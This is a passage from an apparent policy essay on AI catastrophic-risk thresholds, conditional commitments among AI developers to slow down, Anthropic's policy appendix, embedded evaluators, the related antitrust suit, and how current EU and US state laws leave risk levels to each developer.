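Compton's limit was absolute, although he believed that he was in a race with Germany. If the air could ignite, a German bomb would have ignited it too. So if Germany had been certain to test one, an American bomb would have added almost no risk, and a limit on added risk would have let the project continue. Compton rejected that reasoning in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), writing that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, and that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea.

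A physicist who proved that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could also have shown the proof to the enemy, who would have had the same reason to stop. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show their rivals.

The three-in-a-million limit probably never existed. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem in 1942, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. The technical report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946 gives a margin of safety instead of a probability. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have given her a rough figure to express how sure he was. Compton's memoir is better evidence that he was prepared to stop, but he wrote it more than a decade after the first bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

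## Commitments that take effect only if rivals make them too

Compton was prepared to stop regardless of what Germany did, but most AI executives who favour slowing down want their rivals to slow down too. In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to hold back once named rivals do the same. This is meant to keep others from getting ahead, which is the main disadvantage of stopping alone.

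### When a conditional promise works

Suppose a developer and its rival can each hold to a risk threshold or build past it. The table shows invented scores for the four outcomes, with the developer's score first and its rival's second. Higher scores are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets a payoff of 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the developer gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma: building is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both build and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

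Saying "I will hold to the threshold if you do" doesn't change the game by itself, because a developer whose rival holds back can still get 4 by secretly breaking its word. The promise works only if the rival is likely to notice in time. Let q be the chance that the rival detects a breach before it pays off and starts building too, which leaves both with 1. A breach is then worth, on average,

4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q.

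This is less than 3 if q is above one-third. If the rival catches two breaches in three, for example, a breach is worth 2, and neither developer gains by abandoning mutual restraint. Mutual building also remains stable, because a developer that holds back while its rival cheats averages two-thirds of a point, less than the 1 it would get by building. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that its rival will.

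The more a developer gains by building alone, the better the monitoring has to be. If building alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the rival would have to catch about 78% of breaches. But a developer that thought its own system might kill everyone could value building alone at only 2, and would then want to hold back even without monitoring, as long as it trusted its rival to do the same.

False alarms can also end an agreement. If there is a 5% chance of this each month, the agreement has a 46% chance of collapsing within a year (1 − 0.95^12). Some alarms will be hard to classify, which is why Geoffrey Irving thinks a conditional pause may be harder to carry out than a unilateral one.

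The more rivals a conditional commitment covers, the less likely it is to take effect. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all do is 66% with four rivals and 35% with ten. A promise that depends on "everyone" also covers companies that don't exist yet. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June 2026 slowdown pledge because it applied only if every rival did the same, so Anthropic would never have to keep it if even one refused. Naming the rivals makes the condition less open-ended, but it ignores any company not on the list.

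If two developers each promise to stop only after the other has stopped, both can keep building at full speed indefinitely without breaking their promises. To avoid this, either the commitments must require both to stop on the same day, or one developer must stop first.

### Appendix A of Anthropic's policy

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains conditional commitments of this kind. One of its three clauses applies when Anthropic is in the lead, another when its competitors are careful, and the third when a competitor finds a better safeguard.

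The clauses on leading and on careful competitors apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost. The definition also covers a dramatic acceleration, in which AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to speed up further. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest progress it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. A rival's model that could help make biological weapons but couldn't do AI research wouldn't count.

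The definition may soon matter. AI contributed to the near-doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That sounds close to the threshold, but METR's measure may differ from Anthropic's, and Anthropic isn't publicly known to have declared the threshold crossed. Anthropic also clarified in July that the threshold does not cover cases where AI tools only keep overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

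If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has that argument. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has not said how long a significant lead is. If, for example, it led by three months and considered one month too short to be significant, it could delay for about two months, assuming that its rivals kept to their usual speed.

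This is the closest Anthropic comes to a unilateral pause. It needs no cooperation from a competitor, only slowness.

**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This commitment applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can judge it, and to delay until it does. The clause makes no exception for Chinese companies, so a single developer near the frontier, in any country, releases Anthropic from the promise if it can't make that argument.

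If two developers adopted this clause while neither had strong safeguards, neither would have to delay, because each one's condition is that the other is already safe. The clause can help preserve good practice once all the leading companies follow it, but it can't establish that practice. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying it intends to invest in demonstrations of its own safety that others can check.

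Under its general upleveling clause, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. The clause applies to models of any capability, and one competitor is enough to trigger it, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything.

The clauses don't cover a case in which three companies are a few months apart and two are careful while the third is not. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, because nobody has a clear lead and not all the competitors are safe. Only its general statement that it would strongly consider pausing would apply. This is probably the most likely case, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Dario Amodei's account.

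Anthropic also decides alone whether its conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know. It requires strong evidence that they hold before it restrains itself. A developer worried mainly about catastrophe might instead restrain itself until it had strong evidence that a rival was careless.

### Three calls for joint restraint

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. This was an opinion rather than a promise, and its condition is about as strict as possible. He later called for an international standards body to set protocols for new AI models, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea.

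*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by frontier lab employees in July, more modestly asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of the whole frontier. The letter says that the world lacks these tools and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter does not call for an immediate slowdown.

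More than 1,200 people eventually signed. An early count quoted by Mowshowitz found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Musk's company, xAI, was absent from the signatories.

The signatories disagreed about what the tools should be for. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, and thought the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that they might be needed. Such knowledge helps when each developer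 would hold back if it expected the others to, because each can see that its rivals share its worry. Still, employees can't bind their employers by signing a letter.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress now but not a halt to training. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

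Anthropic's only unconditional commitment was to let evaluators check what it does. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this doesn't slow Anthropic down, and that every step that would do so depends on other parties. The criticism is fair, but a conditional promise needs monitoring more than anything else. A developer that opens itself to inspection gives its rivals a reason to trust its later promises.

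Amodei and Hassabis may also want different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. A pause that everyone joined would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz has asked him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

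### How OpenAI, xAI and Meta responded

In September, on the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised outright that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. OpenAI has been less specific about pace. In July it said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to help the government and other developers build the tools to do so.

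Musk first replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to deploy the capabilities they developed. A withheld model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A rival would also learn little from seeing a model withheld, because the company may still be using it to build the next one.

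Meta declined to comment on the July letter, as Gold reported, although its chief scientist had signed.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models help with capabilities research, announced on 30 November, is another outright promise. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from all developers. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough idea of how much restraint it thinks it can exercise alone. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). They did not present these as limits OpenAI had adopted.

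The following table covers only promises and actions on pace and embedded evaluators.

| Company | Promised outright | Conditional on others, or supported in principle | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators; 14-day wait | Appendix A; shared limits on pace | Began work with evaluators; delayed its next pretraining run |
| OpenAI | Evaluators | Tools for pacing, developed with government and rivals | Began admitting evaluators; paused some training after incidents |
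| Google DeepMind | None known | A pause, if every company and country joins (Hassabis's view) | Kept releasing new models |
| xAI | None known | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay | No known step |
| Meta | None known | None known | No known step |

No company is known to have slowed down because a conditional promise required it to, and no two companies are known to have adopted a common limit. As part of its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more, according to UA.News. But the delay did not depend on what any rival did, so it is not evidence that conditional commitments work.

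### Checking a rival's training

Embedded evaluators are the most developed answer to secret breaches. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae reports that Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not cut a finding because it was unfavourable. Amodei expects evaluators to be able to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

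An evaluator working inside the company should be able to notice a large training run, because it occupies many chips for weeks. Smaller research projects are harder to notice. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. Two companies could apply the same rule in good faith and still each conclude that the other was cheating.

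Evaluators have also had less access than originally promised. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing something useful, but writes that, to protect their intellectual property, they have not given evaluators full employee-like access. Any agreement between competitors will have this problem, since the details that would prove compliance are often the ones a company least wants to reveal.

A rival also has to trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it published findings about Anthropic's speed that alarmed many readers, so the family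 connection doesn't show that its work is biased. But if OpenAI agreed to hold back whenever Anthropic did, its position would depend on what these evaluators reported. One remedy would be to let each company choose the evaluators who work inside its competitor, subject to strict confidentiality.

### China and the limits of an agreement among American companies

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. An agreement among American companies alone could hardly gain that much time. If they all stopped and Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, the most advanced models would stop improving only until Chinese developers caught up. On Amodei's estimate of the American lead, that would rarely take more than six to twelve months. If American companies halved their pace instead, Chinese developers would take twelve to twenty-four months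 to catch up, but the total delay would be the same six to twelve months.

He therefore wants to slow China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting American models from theft, and stopping Chinese companies from training on those models' outputs. If this doubled the time Chinese developers needed to catch up, American companies could stop for twice as long. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, and that fear of China is not a strong reason to reject a slowdown.

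The same restrictions make it harder for China to join. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that *China Daily* called the plan a club with membership rules "drafted before the guest list is announced". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, another state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Both newspapers have an obvious interest in opposing export controls. But a conditional promise has to offer each side something it prefers to racing, and a joint slowdown in which one side keeps the other permanently behind may not do that.

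Amodei replies that democracies shouldn't be naive and that agreements with China should be verifiable. He suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the SALT treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles and describes as only just possible. The United States wasn't offering such a limit, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The United States and China did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't restrict research, but exchanging information about accidents might help the two governments interpret an ambiguous event later.

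### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in federal court in Northern California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs' evidence includes the public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the day of the essay, and the employees' letter from July. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

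The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. They have no objection to a company slowing down by itself. A conditional commitment such as "I will slow down if you do" works because each company's restraint depends on the other's, but that dependence also makes it look like an agreement between competitors. A company that stopped unconditionally would run much less legal risk.

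The claim that the companies had already agreed to slow down looks weak on the public record. Altman promised to admit evaluators and supported pacing in general, Musk said research was unlikely to slow, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither had fully endorsed Amodei's plan. The companies may have made private arrangements, but their approving posts don't establish a shared limit. The allegations were untested when the plaintiffs filed, and the companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Even a failed suit could make lawyers reluctant to let rivals discuss how fast they train their models.

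Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the US government to mediate discussions between companies, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different steps. Each company can admit evaluators on its own, but a joint limit on the speed of progress requires competitors to agree on how quickly they will improve their products.

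The plaintiffs would prefer that each company slow down individually, but this brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. If he is right about the danger, leaving each company to decide for itself seems no safer, because each would still face the pressure not to slow down alone that the July letter addressed.

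### Does a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller companies have a different reason to distrust these agreements. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that regulating frontier companies with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection from outside the industry. He doesn't think Anthropic should set the pace, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow everyone down.

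A limit that applies only at the frontier would hurt the leaders first. If they worked at half speed, a startup six months behind could keep working at full speed and catch up in a year. Amodei worries about China for the same reason. It is hard to argue both that a slowdown would let Chinese companies catch up and that it would stop smaller American ones from doing so.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the cost of joining. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, which would be a minor expense for the largest developers but could exceed a startup's budget. If every company that reached the frontier had to pay for similar oversight, some would never get there. The leaders could also save money by agreeing to train fewer expensive models, while their customers would pay the same price for slower improvements.

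Anthropic answers in a footnote to its policy that any oversight system should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Governments or a shared fund could also pay for the evaluators. But exempting companies based on their size would be risky, because a small company with a very dangerous model could undo the restraint of all the others. An exemption based on what a company's models can do would avoid this. Startups like Argil could carry on as before, and a company would face the limit only when its own systems became dangerous.

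The members of a voluntary agreement would still decide where that line falls for their future competitors, and they couldn't make a newcomer accept it. Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier developers is the most effective way to slow the frontier, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

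## Whether a risk threshold makes sense only if it is set for everyone

A voluntary agreement can't bind a company that refuses to join. A developer might therefore conclude that its own risk threshold is pointless until a regulator sets one for everybody. Its reasoning would run as follows:

1. A risk threshold exists to cap the risk that the public bears.
2. That risk depends on what every developer does.
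3. One developer cannot cap it.
4. So a threshold that only one developer keeps has no point.

No single company can hold the public's risk below a chosen level, because that risk depends on every developer, but one company can still lower it. In the earlier example of five developers, a halt by one reduced total risk from 41% to 34%. That reduction has some value even to someone who cares only about the total. The argument's bigger mistake is its opening premise, because a threshold can do more than cap total risk.

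### Three jobs a threshold can do

Only a collective threshold, which a regulator enforces on all the relevant developers, can cap total risk. A developer can't keep total risk below 1% while a single rival poses a 10% risk, even by shutting down.

A threshold can also limit how much risk one developer may impose on other people. Never driving after drinking is a sound rule even on a road full of drunk drivers, because it reduces the danger you pose to others, even though it doesn't make the road safe. To serve this purpose, as with the duty discussed earlier, the threshold has to cap the risk the developer itself creates. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies took into account the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly "in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly".

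The number of developers still affects how strict such a limit should be. If five developers each exposed a person to HSE's maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year, that person's total risk would be almost 5 in 10,000 a year. A conscientious developer can allow for this without anyone else's agreement by keeping to a fifth of the limit.

Finally, a developer can use a threshold to fix in advance what evidence will make it act, so that it can't easily decide afterwards that a risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a fixed limit also gives companies more reason to produce a low estimate, so a useful threshold also fixes the method of estimating the risk. Suppose a system is too dangerous, and there are five defensible ways to estimate its risk, each with an independent 30% chance of giving a figure below the limit. A developer that has committed to one method has a 30% chance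 of wrongly clearing the system, while one that can try all five and then choose has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5).

A single developer can act on a risk threshold alone, but competition may weaken its commitment, depending on what the threshold triggers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run extra tests with outside evaluators. A company can usually take these steps whatever its rivals do. Halting development is a far greater sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected rivals to continue.

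A threshold therefore needs to cover everyone only if its purpose is to cap total risk, which is also the purpose in which the public has the most at stake.

### Who should choose the acceptable total

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators to have the most legitimacy to set the level, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Norway's offshore oil regulations instead make each operator write its own criteria for how much risk of a major accident is acceptable. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, used expected utility theory to argue that criteria written by industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

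Suppose a safety measure costs a company $50 million and prevents expected losses of $20 million to the company and $80 million to its neighbours. The company is better off without the measure, although society as a whole would gain $50 million from it. The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, has since studied four ways of handling risk acceptance criteria, including extending the regulatory requirements, according to its *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*.

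Regulators have usually set risk thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept, copying another industry, or weighing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that copying is the most common method, but it gives no single answer because thresholds vary by industry and country. In a survey they cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

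Existing formulas also give unworkable limits when applied to much larger disasters. Dutch nuclear rules limit the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths to 10⁻⁵/N², which is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred. Nobody intended the formula to cover the deaths of eight billion people, but extended that far it gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, which no developer could ever show that it met.

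Weighing costs and benefits is also harder for AI than for older industries. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefits. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals to ask the public instead, for example through panels of people with different interests.

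The regulator must also choose the period over which harm is counted. Twelve months would match the business year, but Koessler and colleagues note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could occur after that period ends.

### Shared airspace and shared orbits

Air traffic rules apply one limit to all airlines that share an airspace. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, most aircraft now fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, half the earlier distance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, set a target level of safety for this airspace of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from a loss of vertical separation. It allotted half of this to technical errors in keeping height and the rest to other causes, such as mistakes by pilots and controllers.

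Airlines need approval to fly in this airspace. Regional monitoring agencies check how accurately aircraft hold their height, collect reports of deviations and estimate the collision risk from all flights combined. The estimate has at times exceeded the target in some regions, and the authorities have generally responded by improving procedures instead of closing the airspace. The target is a rate, equal to one fatal accident per 200 million flight hours, so it allows more accidents as traffic grows.

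Satellite rules show how risks can add up when nobody limits the total. Since 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission has required satellite licence applicants to show that each satellite has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time in orbit. If 10,000 satellites were each just within this limit, there could be up to ten collisions on average, even though every operator had complied. Each collision would also scatter debris that could hit the remaining satellites. Many satellites do far better than the limit because they can steer out of danger, but the rule doesn't cap the number of satellites or the total risk in orbits shared by operators from several countries.

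### Dividing a total among AI developers

A limit on each AI release would leave the same gap. Suppose instead that a regulator capped the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, from all developers together, at 1 in 10,000. With five developers, equal shares would be 1 in 50,000 each. If each released four models a year and divided its share equally among them, each release could carry a risk of 1 in 200,000. The regulator would have to enforce the yearly share too, or a developer could double its risk by releasing eight models. Older models still in use would also count against the share.

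Dividing the total this way has a useful mathematical property. However the developers' failures are related,

P(at least one system causes a catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N,

where each p is one developer's own risk. If the shares add up to 1 in 10,000, total risk can't exceed that, whether the failures are independent or come from a shared flaw. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how far failures are shared, whereas a developer that caps its added risk has to estimate this.

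The limits may, however, be stricter than necessary. If all the risk came from one shared flaw, five developers each at 1 in 50,000 would together pose a risk of only 1 in 50,000, a fifth of what the regulator was willing to accept. The total could instead exceed the regulator's limit if a catastrophe required two systems acting together and neither developer counted that risk.

The regulator would therefore need to define carefully which catastrophes count. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking, at a minimum, whether the harm would have occurred without the model. This test would excuse both developers in a case like Parfit's two gunmen. To control the total risk, the regulator should count every catastrophe that a developer's system would cause or help to cause, even if a rival's system would have caused it anyway.

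Equal shares are simple, but the regulator could divide the total allowed risk differently. If it gave bigger shares to developers that were already more dangerous, it would reward carelessness. It could also let developers trade their shares, as American power companies have traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide. A developer that could reduce its risk cheaply would sell part of its allowance to one that couldn't. The total would stay the same, but a rich company could buy permission to be several times as dangerous as anyone else. Trading would also require risk estimates reliable enough to put a price on.

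If a sixth developer arrived, equal shares would fall to 1 in 60,000, and the other five might have to make models already in use safer, which would give them a reason to lobby against newcomers. To avoid this, the regulator could hold back part of the total. If it reserved a fifth, the five developers would get 1 in 62,500 each, and the reserve would cover one newcomer at the same level. A second newcomer would have to wait until others gave up part of their shares.

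The regulator would also have to decide whether to set separate limits for misuse, theft and loss of control. The FAA used to limit the risk from each of three rocket-launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A single limit lets a company reduce risk where it is cheapest to do so, but it works only if the regulator can add the risks together. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is little research on how to do this for dangers as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation.

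### Who would check the estimates

Koessler and colleagues expect both developers and governments to struggle with risk estimates, because developers know most about their models and governments know most about likely attackers and society's weak points. They suggest that regulators verify companies' figures and perhaps produce their own. They also suggest having different assessors estimate each step towards a harm, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the final figure.

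A regulator can't confirm probabilities this small from experience. To be 95% confident that a developer's yearly risk was below 1 in 50,000, it would need about 150,000 years without a catastrophe. Air traffic monitors instead calculate the probability of a collision from measured deviations in height, which are small and common. An AI regulator could count events such as agents exceeding their permissions, thefts of models and breaches of misuse filters, but nobody yet knows how many such events correspond to one catastrophe.

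For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. A regulator could apply this advice to the whole industry by choosing an acceptable total risk, working out which safeguards would probably keep risk below that total at each level of capability, and requiring those safeguards from every developer.

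More recent proposals focus on how developers justify their decisions. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers want developers to use safety cases to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while a model is in use. They add that applying thresholds consistently across companies, as aviation does, could help outsiders understand the companies' choices. Without a common level, each developer could use its safety case to argue for a different one.

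### What current rules require

None of the main laws and agreements on frontier AI is known to set a common acceptable probability of catastrophe. Many contain thresholds of another kind. As Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, lawmakers often use thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model, to decide which companies a rule covers. These thresholds don't determine how safe a company's models must be.

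The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act, comes closest to ordinary risk management. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define measurable risk tiers, justify how these keep both individual risks and the overall risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria, and its risk estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a probability.

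In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), one tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can succeed half the time on problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that developers can adopt others. Two companies could therefore accept quite different levels of risk and both claim to comply.

The code makes one clear allowance for rivals' models by exempting a developer's model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption concerns theft, where the case for matching a rival is strongest. But a company that released a very capable open model would free every developer of a weaker model from the commitment. The code has no similar exemption from the commitment on safety measures such as misuse filters, although a model that counts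 as "similarly safe or safer" can skip some outside evaluation.

The EU could still move towards a common level. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, and the Office could gradually establish a minimum by challenging weak justifications. That would take many skilled people. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

California's SB 53 specifies a level of harm but not a probability. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), large developers must disclose how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that "collective safety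 will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An analysis prepared for the California Legislature called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI the law covers. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. The law doesn't otherwise forbid such comparisons in a company's framework.

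New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers set their own risk thresholds. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have shared a legal standard, although judges would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

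Illinois's SB 315 isn't known to set a common risk threshold either. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the bills under discussion in Illinois and New York in mid-2025 would have required companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows its protocol, but a company can pass the audit by following a lax one.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

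| Rule | Common level of acceptable risk | Who chooses the level | Comparison with rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | None | Each signatory | Allowed for security if a more capable open model exists |
| California's SB 53 | None | Each developer | Not generally forbidden |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Each developer | No rule known |
| Illinois's SB 315 | None known | Apparently each developer | No rule known |
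| White House accord | None known | Apparently each company | No rule known |

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in 2026, would extend the approach of California and New York to the whole country, permanently override state laws, and create an emergency power to shut systems down. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, noted that it doesn't require reducing catastrophic risk below any particular level, though he hadn't yet studied the full text. If he is right, the bill would replace the states' rules without setting a common risk limit, which those rules also lack.

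### Objections to a common threshold

The most obvious objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can measure the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of thresholds. Aven and Vinnem (2004) object to predefined limits even in offshore oil, where there is much more experience. They would rather choose safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, understood broadly. Under that approach, a company might keep making a system safer after it had already met a fixed limit.

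Poor risk estimates are a problem for a lone developer's threshold, but they do more damage when a regulator has to divide a total permitted risk among developers. If one company's method gives 0.01% for a system and another's gives 1% for an equally dangerous one, the company with the higher, more honest estimate may have to stop while the other goes ahead. A common method would make the figures comparable, though any mistake in it would affect every developer. Common safeguards for models with specified abilities are a more practical starting point, and a regulator can then add cost-effective improvements.

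Some developers will be beyond any regulator's reach. Suppose a national law cuts the risk from each of four developers from 10% to 0.1%, while a fifth, abroad, stays at 10%. If failures are independent, total risk falls from 41% to about 10.4%. The law has removed about three-quarters of the risk, though it hasn't capped the total at an acceptable level. It would achieve less if the foreign developer sped up in response, or if customers and researchers moved to that developer.

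Countries may also disagree on the level. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* found significant differences between member states' criteria for industrial accidents, and Germany didn't assess accident frequencies. Neighbouring countries can tolerate these differences when most of an accident's victims are local. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries with much stricter limits, so a collective threshold would eventually need an international agreement.

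A regulator might also set the wrong limit for every developer at once. This objection is weaker than it sounds for catastrophes because, as with the unilateralist's curse, one lax developer is enough to cause the harm, so having different limits doesn't protect the public. Suppose whoever sets a limit has a 20% chance of making it too lax, and a developer has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe under a lax limit and almost none under a good one. If five developers set their limits independently, each has an overall risk of 2%, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 9.6%. If one regulator sets the limit for all five, there is a 20% chance that the limit is lax and the combined risk is 41%, which gives an overall risk of 8.2%.

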